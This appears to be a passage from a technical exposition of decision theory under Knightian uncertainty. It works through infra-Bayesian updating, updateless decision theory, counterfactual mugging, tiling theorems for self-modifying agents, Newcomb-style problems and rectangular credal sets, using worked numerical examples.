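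The floor and the scale depend on σ but are the same for every ρ. If S is positive, it follows that for any two continuations ρ and ρ′,

V_o(ρ) > V_o(ρ′) exactly when V(σ, ρ) > V(σ, ρ′),

and the same holds with "less than" or "equal to" in both places. This is Kosoy and Appel's dynamic consistency theorem. An agent that could rewrite its later self's choice after o would find that the later self already ranks the continuations as it does.

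The proof is short because the updated agent still takes one minimum over whole plans, not a separate minimum for each branch. The settled part of each plan is stored in b. The 0.5 is therefore the whole plan's guarantee, shifted and rescaled to a scale from 0 to 1. The agent can't count on a reward of 0.5 after seeing heads, because saying "tails" will earn nothing if it is in COPY.

With a single distribution p, the update reduces to Bayes' rule. The floor equals the off-history value, so step 3 removes that value completely, and the scale is p(o). The agent ends up with p conditioned on o, and b = 0.

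### Further observations and mixtures of hypotheses

An agent usually makes many observations in a row. Applying the identity twice, with F₁ and S₁ for the first observation and F₂ and S₂ for the second, gives

V = (F₁ + S₁F₂) + S₁S₂ · V₂,

where V₂ is the value after both updates. The bracket is the floor for the combined observation and S₁S₂ is its scale, so updating twice has the same effect as updating once on everything observed. The agent does not have to return to its original set each time, because the current pairs carry all it needs from the past.

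The head starts can grow with further updates. Suppose that after heads the agent sees a second fair coin. If this also lands heads, the agent answers as before, and otherwise it earns 0.5 in either environment. After the first coin, b was 0.5 for COPY and 0 for REVERSE HEADS. Updating on a second heads halves the weights and adds 0.25 to both values of b. The new floor is 0.25 and the new scale is 0.5, so COPY's b becomes (0.75 − 0.25)/0.5 = 1 and REVERSE HEADS's b stays at 0. COPY can no longer be the worst case for any option. The deeper the agent goes into an unlikely history, the less its remaining choices contribute to the value of the whole plan, and the more the off-history values determine which environments can still be the worst case.

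When observations are noisy, the agent uses a function L that gives the probability of the observation at each point, instead of sharply dividing histories into those that begin with o and those that do not. Each point then counts towards the cut measure in proportion to L and towards the off-history value in proportion to 1 − L. The rest of the update is the same.

The update also works for an agent with a prior over several partial hypotheses, each now represented by an infradistribution. Let ζ_i be the prior weight of hypothesis i. Substituting the identity into the plan's average value gives

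Σ_i ζ_i V_i(σ, ρ) = Σ_i ζ_i F_i + Σ_i ζ_i S_i · V_{i,o}(ρ).

The first sum on the right is the same for every continuation, so the agent can rank continuations by the second sum. It updates each hypothesis separately and multiplies that hypothesis's prior weight by its scale, as a Bayesian multiplies a prior weight by a likelihood. If every hypothesis is a single distribution, the scales are likelihoods and the formula is Bayes' rule.

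For example, suppose the agent gives prior weight 1/2 to the hypothesis that it is in COPY or REVERSE HEADS, and 1/2 to the hypothesis that the coin lands heads 90% of the time and the agent gets 1 for naming the side it shows. After heads, the weights are proportional to 0.5 × 0.5 and 0.5 × 0.9, which normalize to 5/14 and 9/14. Saying "tails" is now worth 5/14 × 0.5, about 0.18, and saying "heads" is worth 5/14 × 0.1 + 9/14, about 0.68. The agent says "heads", as it would have planned to before the toss, when matching the coin was worth 0.65 on average and always saying "tails" was worth only 0.3.

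The update fails when the scale is 0, because the last step would divide by it. This happens, for example, if the original credal set gains a third environment, in which the coin always lands tails and the agent earns 0.2 whatever it says. After heads, none of this environment's measure is left, but its off-history value of 0.2 remains. The floor is 0.2, and the guarantee would still be 0.2 if everything after heads earned 1, so the scale is 0. Dynamic consistency holds trivially, because before the toss the agent was already indifferent between saying "heads" and "tails" after heads. Oddly, the third environment makes all the agent's options equal even though seeing heads rules that environment out.

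A Bayesian faces a similar breakdown when it conditions on an event of probability 0. Kosoy and Appel use the prior to protect against it. If the third environment is a separate hypothesis, its scale of 0 gives it no weight after heads, and the agent chooses as though it had never considered that environment. A hypothesis under which everyone is doomed, or everything will be wonderful, whatever the agent does also has no effect on the choice, because it adds the same amount to the value of every plan. How the agent divides its uncertainty between the prior and the sets therefore matters, since an environment that would be harmless as a separate hypothesis can paralyse the agent as a member of a larger set.

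### Dependence on what did not happen

Like Bayes' rule, the infra-Bayesian update requires a prior and an observation. It also requires a utility function and a policy for the histories that did not occur, and changing either of these can reverse the agent's choice.

Suppose first that the agent had a different policy and had mistakenly settled on saying "heads" after tails. The off-history values would then be 0 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. The floor would be 0 and the scale 0.5, so REVERSE HEADS would now have the head start of 0.5. After heads, saying "heads" would be worth 0.6 and saying "tails" 0, so the agent would say "heads". This is the right response to its earlier mistake, because "always heads" guarantees 0.3 and saying the opposite of the coin guarantees 0.

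But "always tails" would have guaranteed 0.5. The dynamic consistency theorem compares only policies that agree about the histories that did not occur. An agent that updates correctly chooses the best actions given what its policy does in those histories, and if those other choices are bad, the policy as a whole may be bad too. To get the best guarantee, the agent has to know what an optimal policy would have done in the histories that did not occur, which can take a lot of computation.

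If the original policy stayed the same but REVERSE HEADS paid 1 after tails instead of 0.5, both off-history values would be 0.5, so neither environment would start with an advantage. The agent would compare 0.1 for "heads" with 0 for "tails" and say "heads", as the prior-by-prior updater does. Its choice would change even though nothing in the heads branch had changed. The agent has therefore given up consequentialism, and the update makes this explicit by including the other branch's payoffs in b.

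In the urn problem that Hanany and Klibanoff use, this dependence also affects what look like the agent's beliefs. Let r be the number of red balls, which can be anywhere from 30 to 50, and suppose the agent hears "not yellow".

| | First tree (yellow pays 0) | Second tree (yellow pays 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Off-history value | 0 | (80 − r)/120 |
| Floor | 0 | 30/120 |
| Scale | 70/120 | 90/120 |
| Updated value of betting on black | 4/7 | 4/9 |
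| Updated value of betting on red | 3/7 | 5/9 |

The agent bets on black in the first tree and on red in the second, as it planned. In each tree, the update narrows the set to a single distribution, so the updated values are ordinary probabilities. These are the probabilities for an urn with 30 red balls in the first tree and 50 in the second, although the agent has the same credal set and is told the same thing in both. In the second tree, an extra red ball replaces a yellow one that would have paid 1 for certain, so every bet does worst when there are as many red balls as possible.

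The agent has not learned how many red balls there are. An updated infradistribution combines what the agent thinks about the world with what it had at stake in the outcomes it has now ruled out, so it is not a belief in the usual sense, which would be independent of the agent's goals.

The scale equals 70/120 in the first tree, the lowest probability of "not yellow" in the credal set, and 90/120 in the second, the highest. Kosoy and Appel call it a probability relative to the off-history utilities, but they also warn that it measures how much is at stake after the observation. Scales need not add up to 1. In the second tree, with the plan to bet on red, the scale for hearing "yellow" is 50/120, so the two scales add up to 140/120.

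### Gilboa and Schmeidler's earlier rule

Economists Gilboa and Schmeidler published much the same rule in 1993, nearly thirty years earlier, in a study of how agents that use maximin expected utility might update. The agent fixes an act that represents what it gets if the event does not occur. After the event occurs, it prefers one option to another exactly when it preferred them in that order beforehand, with each option combined with the fixed act. Kosoy has said that this is the correct update rule and that the infra-Bayesian rule is equivalent to it. Gilboa and Schmeidler describe beliefs through the agent's ranking of acts, without a-measures or concave functionals.

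The equivalence depends on which act the agent fixes. *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* gives axioms for prior-by-prior updating and credits Gilboa and Schmeidler with axioms for another well-known rule, the Dempster–Shafer rule. Their approach yields this rule when the fixed act gives the best possible prize. For many credal sets, including the urn problem's, the rule amounts to keeping only the distributions that gave the observation its highest probability. In the urn problem, only the distribution with 50 red balls remains.

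The Dempster–Shafer rule therefore agrees with the infra-Bayesian update in the second tree, where a yellow ball does pay the best prize. In the first tree a yellow ball pays nothing, but the rule still keeps the distribution with 50 red balls, so the agent bets on red after planning to bet on black. Prior-by-prior updating fails only in the second tree, so neither standard rule is dynamically consistent in both. To be consistent in both, the agent has to complete its options with what its own plan would have earned on a yellow ball. Hanany and Klibanoff distinguish their own dynamically consistent rules from Gilboa and Schmeidler's.

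Kosoy sees the main novelty of infra-Bayesianism as its combination of imprecise probability with reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by acting and receiving rewards, rather than its update rule. Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, a later introduction to the theory, accordingly starts with environments, policies and regret before generalizing them. An agent's regret on a hypothesis is the best guarantee any policy has under that hypothesis, minus the guarantee of the agent's own policy. A family of hypotheses is learnable if a sufficiently patient agent can bring its regret close to 0 on each of them without knowing in advance which is true.

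Kosoy and Appel prove that an agent will learn any learnable countable family of hypotheses if it maximizes its average guarantee under a prior that gives every hypothesis some weight. If a policy learns the family, its average regret shrinks to 0 as the agent becomes more patient. The maximizing policy's average regret is at least as low, so it also shrinks to 0. Since no regret is negative, this can happen only if the regret on each hypothesis shrinks to 0.

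This result is about policies chosen at the start, and an agent that stopped following its policy could lose the benefit. If the agent can supply the off-history values, dynamic consistency lets it choose again after every observation and keep the guarantee. Kosoy is less sure that a practical agent needs the exact update, and has said that good learning algorithms seem more important in practice than a good update rule.

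## Choosing a whole policy from the start

An agent can also keep to its plan without any update rule by working out the best policy before it observes anything and then following that policy. Its observations still affect its actions but not its ranking of policies.

Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009 for agents with a single probability distribution. Even with a single distribution, an agent can reject its own best plan when something predicts what it would do.

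### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov described the standard example in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, a perfect predictor whom the agent trusts, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $100, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid the $10 after heads. The agent knows these rules in advance. (These are the stakes that Demski and colleagues use. Nesov's were $100 and $10,000.)

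If the agent values each dollar equally, a policy of paying is worth ½ × (−10) + ½ × 100 = $45, and a policy of refusing is worth $0. But once a precise agent conditions on seeing heads, paying just loses $10, so the agent refuses. Before the toss, it would have given up as much as $45 to bind itself to pay. An updateless agent still ranks the two policies at $45 and $0 after seeing heads, so it pays without needing to bind itself.

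Demski and colleagues vary the problem to show when an updateless agent acts as if it had updated. Omega's coin now has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and the agent sees some practice tosses before the real one. Suppose that if the real toss lands tails, Omega considers what the agent would have done on heads after the same practice tosses. If those tosses put the probability of heads at h, a policy of paying is worth 100(1 − h) − 10h. The agent should therefore pay only if h is below 10/11, which means it learns from the practice tosses as any Bayesian would.

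Now suppose that Omega considers every series of practice tosses the agent might have seen, and pays the $100 with a probability equal to the agent's overall probability of paying. Each percentage point of that probability adds 50 cents to the agent's expected winnings on tails and costs it at most 10 cents on heads. The agent should therefore pay no matter what the practice tosses show. In both versions, the agent uses evidence only to the extent that Omega does.

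Dai's original theory, now called UDT 1.0, chooses one action at a time. After an observation o, the agent still uses its prior and picks the action a with the highest expected utility given that it responds to o with a. This can go wrong when the agent has to coordinate with itself. For example, suppose an agent presses a red or a green button, forgets having done so, is told that this is its second try, and presses again. It earns $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing for one of each. A UDT 1.0 agent presses red if it assigns a probability above 2/3 to its other choice being red. Under Dai's revised theory, UDT 1.1, the agent compares whole policies, so it presses green both times.

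### The policy with the highest guarantee

A worst-case agent can use the same procedure as UDT 1.1, with a guarantee in place of an expected utility. For a set S of environments, it follows a policy π that maximizes

G(π) = min over e in S of E_e[U | π].

In the coin example, an agent limited to definite answers therefore still says "tails" after seeing heads.

Counterfactual mugging also has a worst-case version, in which the agent knows only that the probability h of heads lies within some range. A policy of paying has an expected value of 100 − 110h dollars. If h lies between 0.4 and 0.6, paying has an expected value of at least $34, so the agent pays. If h might be as high as 0.95, paying could lose $4.50 on average, so the agent refuses. The agent pays if the highest value of h in the range is below 10/11. A prior-by-prior updater that has seen heads refuses whatever the range, because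 under every distribution in its set, paying now yields −$10 and refusing yields $0.

Kosoy and Appel proved that infra-Bayesian beliefs can reproduce this rule, in a theorem they call Maximin UDT. It covers environments that respond to an agent's policy as well as to its actions. Such an environment takes the policy, the history so far and the latest action, and returns a probability distribution over the next observation. For each policy π, the agent collects the distributions over histories that π produces in the environments in S and pairs each of them with b = 0. It then completes and normalizes these sets much as it would complete a single infradistribution. If Θ(π) is the completed set for π, then for every utility function U,

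argmax_π inf over e in S of E_e[U | π] = argmax_π E_Θ(π)(U).

Both sides give the same policies because completing the sets doesn't change their worst-case values, and normalizing them shifts and rescales those values by the same amounts for every policy. If S contains only one environment, the rule is UDT 1.1 for a precise agent.

The theorem requires that changes to what a policy does in the distant future have little effect on what happens now, with a single time horizon that works for every environment in S. Kosoy and Appel need this condition to prove that a best policy exists. It allows a predictor that fills a box according to what the agent will do in the next hundred rounds, but excludes one that fills the box only if the agent will behave well forever, because then a change in the policy a billion rounds away could empty the box today.

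The updateless agent picks its policy once, at the start. An infra-Bayesian agent can reach the same policy while updating as it goes, because the dynamic consistency theorem also holds when the environment responds to the policy. With a predictor, the update needs a separate off-history value for each continuation, because what the agent does after heads can affect what it would have earned after tails. In the coin example, this value was the same whatever the agent said after heads. The floor is now the lowest guarantee that any continuation would give if everything after the observation earned 0. The scale is the highest guarantee that any continuation would give if everything after the observation earned 1, minus the floor.

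In counterfactual mugging with a fair coin, let losing $10 have utility 0 and gaining $100 have utility 1, so getting nothing has utility 1/11. Refusing gives the floor, 1/22, and paying gives the scale, 1 − 1/22 = 21/22.

| | Pay after heads | Refuse after heads |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility from heads | 0 | 1/22 |
| Off-history value, from tails | 1/2 | 1/22 |
| Value of the whole policy | 1/2 | 1/11 |
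| Value after updating on heads | 10/21 | 1/21 |

The updated agent pays, as it would have planned to. To update, it must still know its whole policy for the histories that did not occur. Kosoy and Appel describe this as a theoretical ideal that real agents don't meet. They also point out that the theorem assumes the agent already has the right description of the problem, and they think it more interesting to ask whether an agent that faces a problem repeatedly could learn it.

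### Why no rewrite beats the best policy

Suppose that an updateless worst-case agent could replace itself with any of a range of successors. Two assumptions are enough to show that it has nothing to gain:

1. Every successor r behaves like some policy π_r that the agent could already follow.
2. Payoffs depend only on behavior. In every environment e in S, E_e[U | r] = E_e[U | π_r].

Let π* be the policy with the highest guarantee. Then

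G(r) = min_e E_e[U | r] = min_e E_e[U | π_r] = G(π_r) ≤ G(π*).

The agent will follow π* anyway, so no successor improves on what it already has.

The same argument applies if the agent considers rewriting itself later. After seeing heads, an updateless agent still ranks its options by G, so the inequality still holds. An infra-Bayesian agent that has updated on heads assigns different values to continuations but ranks them in the same order, so it would not gain from a rewrite either. The argument does not cover the prior-by-prior updater, because its last step assumes that the agent will carry out π*.

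This result is weak in two ways. It allows ties, so the agent could still accept a successor that thinks quite differently but behaves the same. The proof also doesn't depend on G being a minimum, so an agent that ranked policies by their average or best-case payoff would be stable for the same reason. The result therefore shows that worst-case agents need not want to rewrite themselves, but it gives no reason to prefer them to other agents that choose whole policies.

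### Where the assumptions fail

Payoffs may depend on how an agent computes its choices. Suppose COPY and REVERSE HEADS both pay an extra 0.1 to any agent whose code contains only one probability distribution. The worst-case agent could then raise its guarantee from 0.5 to 0.6 by turning itself into a precise agent that always says "tails". Omega can read all of the code to predict what the agent will do without creating this incentive to self-modify, as long as it treats any two programs with the same policy alike.

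A worst-case agent is harder to tempt with such bonuses than a precise agent. If only REVERSE HEADS paid the bonus, the rewritten agent would earn 0.5 in COPY and 0.85 in REVERSE HEADS, so its guarantee would still be 0.5. A precise agent would want the bonus if it gave REVERSE HEADS any positive probability.

A successor may also have abilities that the agent lacks. In the coin example, an agent limited to definite answers would give up some reward for a successor with a random number generator that the environment could not read, because randomizing raises the guarantee. Or suppose the agent earns 1 for naming a particular digit of an enormous number but has no time to calculate the digit. If it has no information about the digit, any definite answer guarantees 0, while a fast enough successor would guarantee 1. A policy of giving the right digit exists mathematically, but the agent can't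 carry it out. The first assumption is therefore demanding for a machine that could acquire better hardware.

The guarantee also covers only the environments in S. Suppose the agent has hard-wired "always tails" and then thinks of a third environment, which pays 1 for "heads" and 0 for "tails" however the coin lands. With this environment added to the set, "always tails" guarantees 0, while "always heads" and matching the coin each guarantee 0.3. The agent would now give up as much as 0.3 to undo the hard-wiring. Without the hard-wiring, it could recalculate and switch, but it would then judge policies by a different set from the one it started with. The proof assumes a fixed set, so it doesn't show whether the agent should make that change.

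### Agents that approve of successors like themselves

Demski and colleagues say that a set of properties "tiles" if an agent that has them is not motivated to change them. Earlier researchers mostly studied tiling in agents that act only on what they can prove. Such an agent has trouble trusting a successor that uses the same formal system, because Löb's theorem prevents a consistent system from proving in general that whatever it proves is true. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that agents that reason with probabilities do not face this obstacle. According to Demski and colleagues, however, nobody had yet published a tiling theorem for updateless decision theory.

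In their model, some of an agent's actions modify the agent, forcing it to respond in particular ways to particular observations. Each of these actions has a double that looks the same from outside but leaves the agent unmodified, such as a robot pretending to solder its own circuits. Any policy that includes self-modification therefore has an equivalent without it, in which the agent performs the doubles and chooses the responses that the modifications would have forced. If payoffs depend only on outward behavior, both policies have the same expected utility, so UDT 1.1 with a single distribution is stable in the sense that it never strictly prefers a policy that includes self-modification.

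Demski and colleagues don't find choosing a whole policy from the start very satisfying, because an agent that does so has no later decisions to trust, and they think no powerful agent could realistically work that way. They want tiling theorems that satisfy what they call the Vingean Principle, which requires allowing for an agent that can't predict what its successor will do. They therefore turn to UDT 1.0, which chooses each action while uncertain about its other actions.

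UDT 1.0 can want to rewrite itself, since an agent that expects to press red would do better by becoming one that presses green. One theorem excludes such cases by assuming that if another policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, the agent also rates each of that policy's actions, judged individually, at least as highly as its own. Under this assumption, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. The paper that proves this theorem also criticizes it, because the agent trusts itself only because of an unjustified assumption that its own decisions are good.

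Their third theorem has the agent reason about its own decision procedure. It considers only self-modifications that force a single response to a single other observation and cannot set off further modifications. The proof has three main steps:

1. A self-modification is worth the same as its harmless double combined with the forced response, so it is worth no more than the best pair of ordinary choices.
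2. The agent expects at least as much from making the first choice of that pair and leaving the second to its own later maximizing as it does from the best pair it can name.
3. The agent knows that it will in fact maximize later, so the value in step 2 is simply the value of its best ordinary action.

The agent doesn't need to know what it will choose later, but it does need to know how good that choice will be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move is before you know the move, and describe it as almost a violation of the Vingean Principle. They also assume that the choice that looks best by itself is part of the best pair.

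*Tiling Without Omniscience*, a follow-up paper, weakens the assumption that the agent knows the value of its later choices. If the agent's estimate of that value is too low by at most ε, and the other assumptions hold exactly, it prefers a self-modifying action by at most ε. The paper then considers an agent that faces the same choices repeatedly and corrects its estimates as it receives rewards. Under further conditions, its preference for self-modification, averaged over all rounds so far, approaches 0. The agent may still want to modify itself in some rounds, but the preference becomes small or such rounds become rare.

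Those further conditions are substantial. One version of the theorem requires that the agent's action after one observation give it no information about what it would do after another, and that one action be best whatever its other choice is. The paper gives an example in which the second condition holds but the first fails. Action A earns 0.9 or 0.2, depending on the agent's other choice, and action B earns 0.8 or 0.1, so A is better by 0.1 either way. But if the agent tends to combine A with the choice that yields 0.2, and B with the choice that yields 0.8, it will expect more from B.

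Another version replaces these conditions with a commitment to explore. The agent must try every combination of ordinary choices infinitely often, but less and less frequently. It never has to try an irreversible modification, because a matching pair of ordinary choices has the same value. An agent that faces the problem only once cannot use this approach. All the versions assume that a modification changes a single response and leaves the agent's system of beliefs in place, so they do not cover a successor that forms its beliefs separately.

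All of these theorems are about expected utility. The UDT 1.1 theorem carries over directly to worst-case agents if, in every environment in the set, payoffs depend only on behavior, as the proof above shows. The UDT 1.0 proof that relies on the assumption about good decisions uses only how the agent ranks its options, so it would also work for worst-case guarantees, but the coin example violates that assumption.

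Suppose a worst-case agent has seen heads and also has Knightian uncertainty about what it would have said after tails. Saying "heads" fits two policies, matching the coin and always saying "heads", and both guarantee 0.3. Saying "tails" fits always saying "tails", which guarantees 0.5, and saying the opposite of the coin, which guarantees 0. The worst case is 0.3 for "heads" and 0 for "tails", so the agent says "heads". By the same reasoning, it would say "tails" after tails.

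The agent therefore matches the coin and guarantees only 0.3. Although it has not updated on anything, it has the same reason to rewrite itself as the prior-by-prior updater. The example also breaks the third theorem's assumption about pairs of choices, because "heads" looks best after heads when judged alone, but the best pair of choices is to say "tails" both times. A worst-case agent has to choose its whole policy at once, or at least know the rest of the policy when it makes each choice, as the infra-Bayesian update requires.

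The learning results do not carry over as they stand. They rely on the agent checking its estimates against its average rewards, but those rewards come from its actual environment, so they do not show what the same choices would have earned in the worst environment in its set.

### Making the worst case predict correctly

The Maximin UDT theorem allows environments to respond to an agent's policy, whereas standard learning algorithms assume that an environment responds only to the agent's past actions and observations. Kosoy and Appel convert many policy-dependent problems into sets of environments that satisfy this assumption. They replace a predictor with a family of environments, each with a different prediction built in, and give the agent Knightian uncertainty about which one it is in. If the agent ever acts against the built-in prediction, it goes to "Nirvana", an imaginary state with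 infinite reward.

Counterfactual mugging has two such environments, one where the agent is predicted to pay and one where it is predicted to refuse. The table gives expected payoffs in dollars.

| Policy | Environment that predicts payment | Environment that predicts refusal | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay, without Nirvana | 45 | −5 | −5 |
| Refuse, without Nirvana | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Pay, with Nirvana | 45 | ∞ | 45 |
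| Refuse, with Nirvana | ∞ | 0 | 0 |

Without Nirvana, the worst case for a policy of paying is that the agent pays after heads and gets nothing after tails, so it refuses. With Nirvana, an environment that predicts wrongly has a 50% chance of giving the agent infinite reward, so it can't be the worst case. The worst case for each policy is now the environment that predicts it correctly, and the agent pays.

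The agent never expects to reach Nirvana. Because it assumes the worst case, the infinite reward only removes environments with wrong predictions from the minimum. The agent's policy must also be deterministic. If the agent randomized, it would have some chance of acting against the prediction built into each environment, so every environment would have infinite expected reward.

*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* replaces the infinite reward, which may look arbitrary, with a logical contradiction. When the agent acts against the built-in prediction, that branch ends and its probability disappears from the total. The agent minimizes its worst-case expected loss, and the best outcome has a loss of 0, so the missing probability counts as if it had led to the best outcome.

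The same paper applies this to the XOR blackmail problem. An agent's house has a 1% chance of a termite infestation that would cost $1 million. A blackmailer who knows whether there are termites, and can predict the agent, sends a letter only if exactly one of two things is true: there are no termites and the agent will pay $1,000, or there are termites and the agent will not pay. An agent that pays on receiving a letter gets one 99% of the time and still has termites 1% of the time. On a scale where $1 million is a loss of 1, its expected loss is 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 = 0.01099. An agent that refuses has an expected loss of 0.01. When the agent pays, a wrong prediction removes the termite branch and leaves no loss, so the worst case is again a correct prediction, and the agent therefore refuses to pay.

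Both methods fail if the agent never has a chance to contradict a wrong prediction. This happens in a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. Box A always contains $1,000. Omega puts $1 million in box B only if it predicts that the agent will take box B alone if the agent sees that box B is full. An agent that would do so finds box B full and gets $1 million, while an agent that would take both boxes finds box B empty and gets $1,000.

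The next table compares two policies that both take both boxes when box B is empty.

| Policy when box B is full | Environment that predicts "B alone" | Environment that predicts "both" | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take B alone | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Take both | ∞ | 1,000 | 1,000 |

If the environment wrongly predicts "both", box B is empty. An agent that would have taken B alone never sees a full box, so it cannot prove the prediction wrong and reach Nirvana. The wrong prediction therefore remains the worst case, and the agent is indifferent between a policy that actually earns $1 million and one that earns $1,000.

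The simple stability result still applies to this agent. Within its set of environments, payoffs depend only on behavior and no successor guarantees more than $1,000, so the agent has no reason to rewrite itself. It can be reflectively stable and still lose $999,000 because it represents the problem wrongly. If it used the sets from the Maximin UDT theorem, it would link each policy directly to what a perfect predictor would do. Taking B alone would then be worth $1 million and taking both boxes $1,000, so it would correctly take B alone.

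*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* uses a condition called pseudocausality to separate the cases. A problem is pseudocausal if it has an optimal policy such that every worse policy has some chance of reaching a situation where the two policies act differently. Counterfactual mugging meets this condition because an agent that refuses to pay differs from the optimal agent after heads, which it sees half the time. The transparent-box problem does not, because an agent that would take both boxes differs from the optimal agent only when box B is full, and it never sees a full box. When an agent faces a pseudocausal problem repeatedly, the lowest loss it can guarantee in the model approaches the lowest loss possible in the real problem.

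A small error rate in the predictor makes Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes pseudocausal. Suppose that with probability ε, Omega fills box B even when it predicts that the agent will take both boxes. An agent that would take only B then has some chance of contradicting that prediction, and if Nirvana has infinite reward, any positive ε is enough to make the problem pseudocausal. Kosoy and Appel showed that the agent can treat a perfect predictor the same way by assigning an infinitesimal probability to finding the box full.

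If a contradiction removes probability instead of giving an infinite reward, the game must also be repeated for the agent to prefer taking B alone. In a single round, taking B alone and taking both have the same worst expected loss, because the chance of a contradiction is only ε and its benefit is limited. If the predictor is wrong every time, an agent that takes B alone avoids a contradiction for n rounds with probability (1 − ε)^n. For ε = 0.01, this is about 0.37 after 100 rounds and less than 0.01 after 500. With enough rounds, a predictor that is always wrong is no longer the worst case, and the agent does best by taking B alone.

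## Other ways to restore consistency

The infra-Bayesian update and updateless choice both keep an agent to its plan by letting branches that did not occur affect its choices. Economists and philosophers have proposed other remedies for the same reversal, some of which don't depend on those branches. *Two out of three ain't bad* (Siniscalchi, 2009) describes the options as a choice of two from consequentialism, dynamic consistency, and complete freedom in how an agent may respond to Knightian uncertainty. A theory can't have all three in full, but it can have each in part.

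### Enlarging the credal set

Epstein and Schneider (2003), in *Recursive multiple-priors*, keep consequentialism and dynamic consistency but allow only certain credal sets. Suppose an agent will learn whether an event F has happened. It can take the probability of F from one distribution in its set (m), the probabilities given F from another (p), and the probabilities given not-F from a third (p′). The set is rectangular if it contains every combination of this kind,

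m(F) · p(· | F) + m(not F) · p′(· | not F).

When there are several observations, the condition applies at each step.

In a rectangular set, the worst distribution for one branch can always occur together with the worst distribution for another. The agent can therefore calculate a policy's guarantee from the worst cases of its branches:

V(π) = min over m of Σ_o m(o) · (min over p of E_p[u(π) | o]).

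A better worst case in one branch cannot lower this value, so a prior-by-prior updater has no reason to depart from its plan. Epstein and Schneider also prove the converse, that an agent using maximin expected utility after every observation is dynamically consistent only if its set of priors is rectangular and it updates prior by prior.

The set in the coin example is not rectangular. The smallest rectangular set that contains it adds two environments, each of which behaves like COPY on one side of the coin and like REVERSE HEADS on the other.

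| Plan | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | COPY on heads, REVERSE HEADS on tails | REVERSE HEADS on heads, COPY on tails | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Match the coin | 1 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.3 |
| Always say "heads" | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Say the opposite of the coin | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |

The agent now plans to match the coin, does so after seeing heads, and no longer wants to bind itself. But it has become consistent by changing its plan to fit its later choice. Its guarantee over the two environments it originally considered has fallen from 0.5 to 0.3, the same as if it had stayed inconsistent. If it can randomize, the guarantee falls from 0.632 to 0.513, again the same as the inconsistent agent's.

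Epstein and Schneider distinguish the probability laws an agent considers possible from the set of priors that represents its preferences. Only the set of priors reflects the agent's reasoning, such as backward induction. On this account, the agent can choose as if the environment might change with the coin without believing that it might. That makes the enlarged set easier to accept as a description of behavior, but an agent that cares about its guarantee in the environments it considers possible would still gain 0.2 by going back to "always tails".

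The same thing happens in the urn problem. The agent knows that exactly 40 of the 120 balls are black, but in the smallest rectangular set the probability of black ranges from about 0.26 to 0.43. In the second tree, where yellow pays 1, a bet on black is now worth 0.583 and a bet on red 0.571, so the agent plans to bet on black. Epstein and Schneider find this reversal in their own version of the urn and accept that dynamic consistency is problematic in such settings.

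They think it is natural in many others, including typical models in macroeconomics and finance. One of their examples is a number that goes up or down by 1 at each step, where the agent knows only that the probability of a rise lies in some interval. If nothing ties the probability at one step to the probability at the next, the rectangular set is the right description. Robust Markov decision processes, which engineers and AI researchers use to plan with uncertain transition probabilities, usually rely on the same condition. It lets the planner take the worst case separately at each state and solve the problem backwards. The condition suits the coin example only if the environment after heads could really differ from the environment after tails.

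Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2020), in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, compare the enlargement to adding experts to a committee. The committee follows its members when they agree and otherwise judges each option by its most pessimistic estimate. In the coin example, it starts with one expert who believes in COPY and one who believes in REVERSE HEADS. To avoid later regret, it must add a third expert who expects COPY after heads and REVERSE HEADS after tails, although neither of the first two thinks this is possible. The committee could also become consistent by keeping only one expert, but Bastianello and colleagues see no objective way to pick the best one.

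Whether a set is rectangular depends on what the agent will observe and in what order. Gul and Pesendorfer (2018), in *Evaluating Ambiguous Random Variables and Updating by Proxy*, object that a theory restricted to rectangular sets cannot analyze problems in which agents choose their own information. Requiring rectangularity also causes problems when several agents observe different things. Aryal and Stauber (2014), in *A Note on Kuhn's Theorem with Ambiguity Averse Players*, construct a game in which two players share imprecise beliefs about a third. If each player also treats its opponents' strategies as independent, these beliefs cannot in general be rectangular for both players.

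*Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes* (Marinacci, Principi and Stanca, 2026) extends the condition beyond sets of priors. In its version, a plan's initial value must be a function of its values after each possible observation, and raising one of those later values must never lower the initial value. The original coin example fails this test under prior-by-prior updating. Changing the answer after heads from "tails" to "heads" raises the plan's value after that observation from 0 to 0.1 but lowers its initial value from 0.5 to 0.3.

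### Keeping only the priors that support the plan

Hanany and Klibanoff leave the credal set as it is and give up consequentialism. Their agent applies Bayes' rule to only some of its distributions, which it chooses so that its plan still looks best.

The agent first finds the priors that support its plan, meaning those under which the planned continuation is at least as good as any other available continuation once the observation has come in. It may then keep any closed, convex set of updated distributions in which a supporting one, p, gives the planned continuation its lowest value. If ρ is the planned continuation and ρ′ is an alternative, then

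min_q E_q[u(ρ′)] ≤ E_p[u(ρ′)] ≤ E_p[u(ρ)] = min_q E_q[u(ρ)].

The first step holds because a minimum is never above any single value, the second because p supports the plan, and the last because p is the worst case for ρ. The plan is therefore still optimal after the update. Many sets meet this condition. The most cautious rule keeps every prior under which the planned continuation has at least as high a value as it does under some supporting prior.

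In the coin example, let w be the probability of REVERSE HEADS. After heads, saying "tails" is worth w and saying "heads" is worth 1 − 0.9w, so "tails" is at least as good as "heads" when w is at least 10/19. The most cautious rule keeps only the distributions with w between 10/19 and 1. The worst case is then 10/19 for "tails" and 0.1 for "heads", so the agent says "tails", as it planned.

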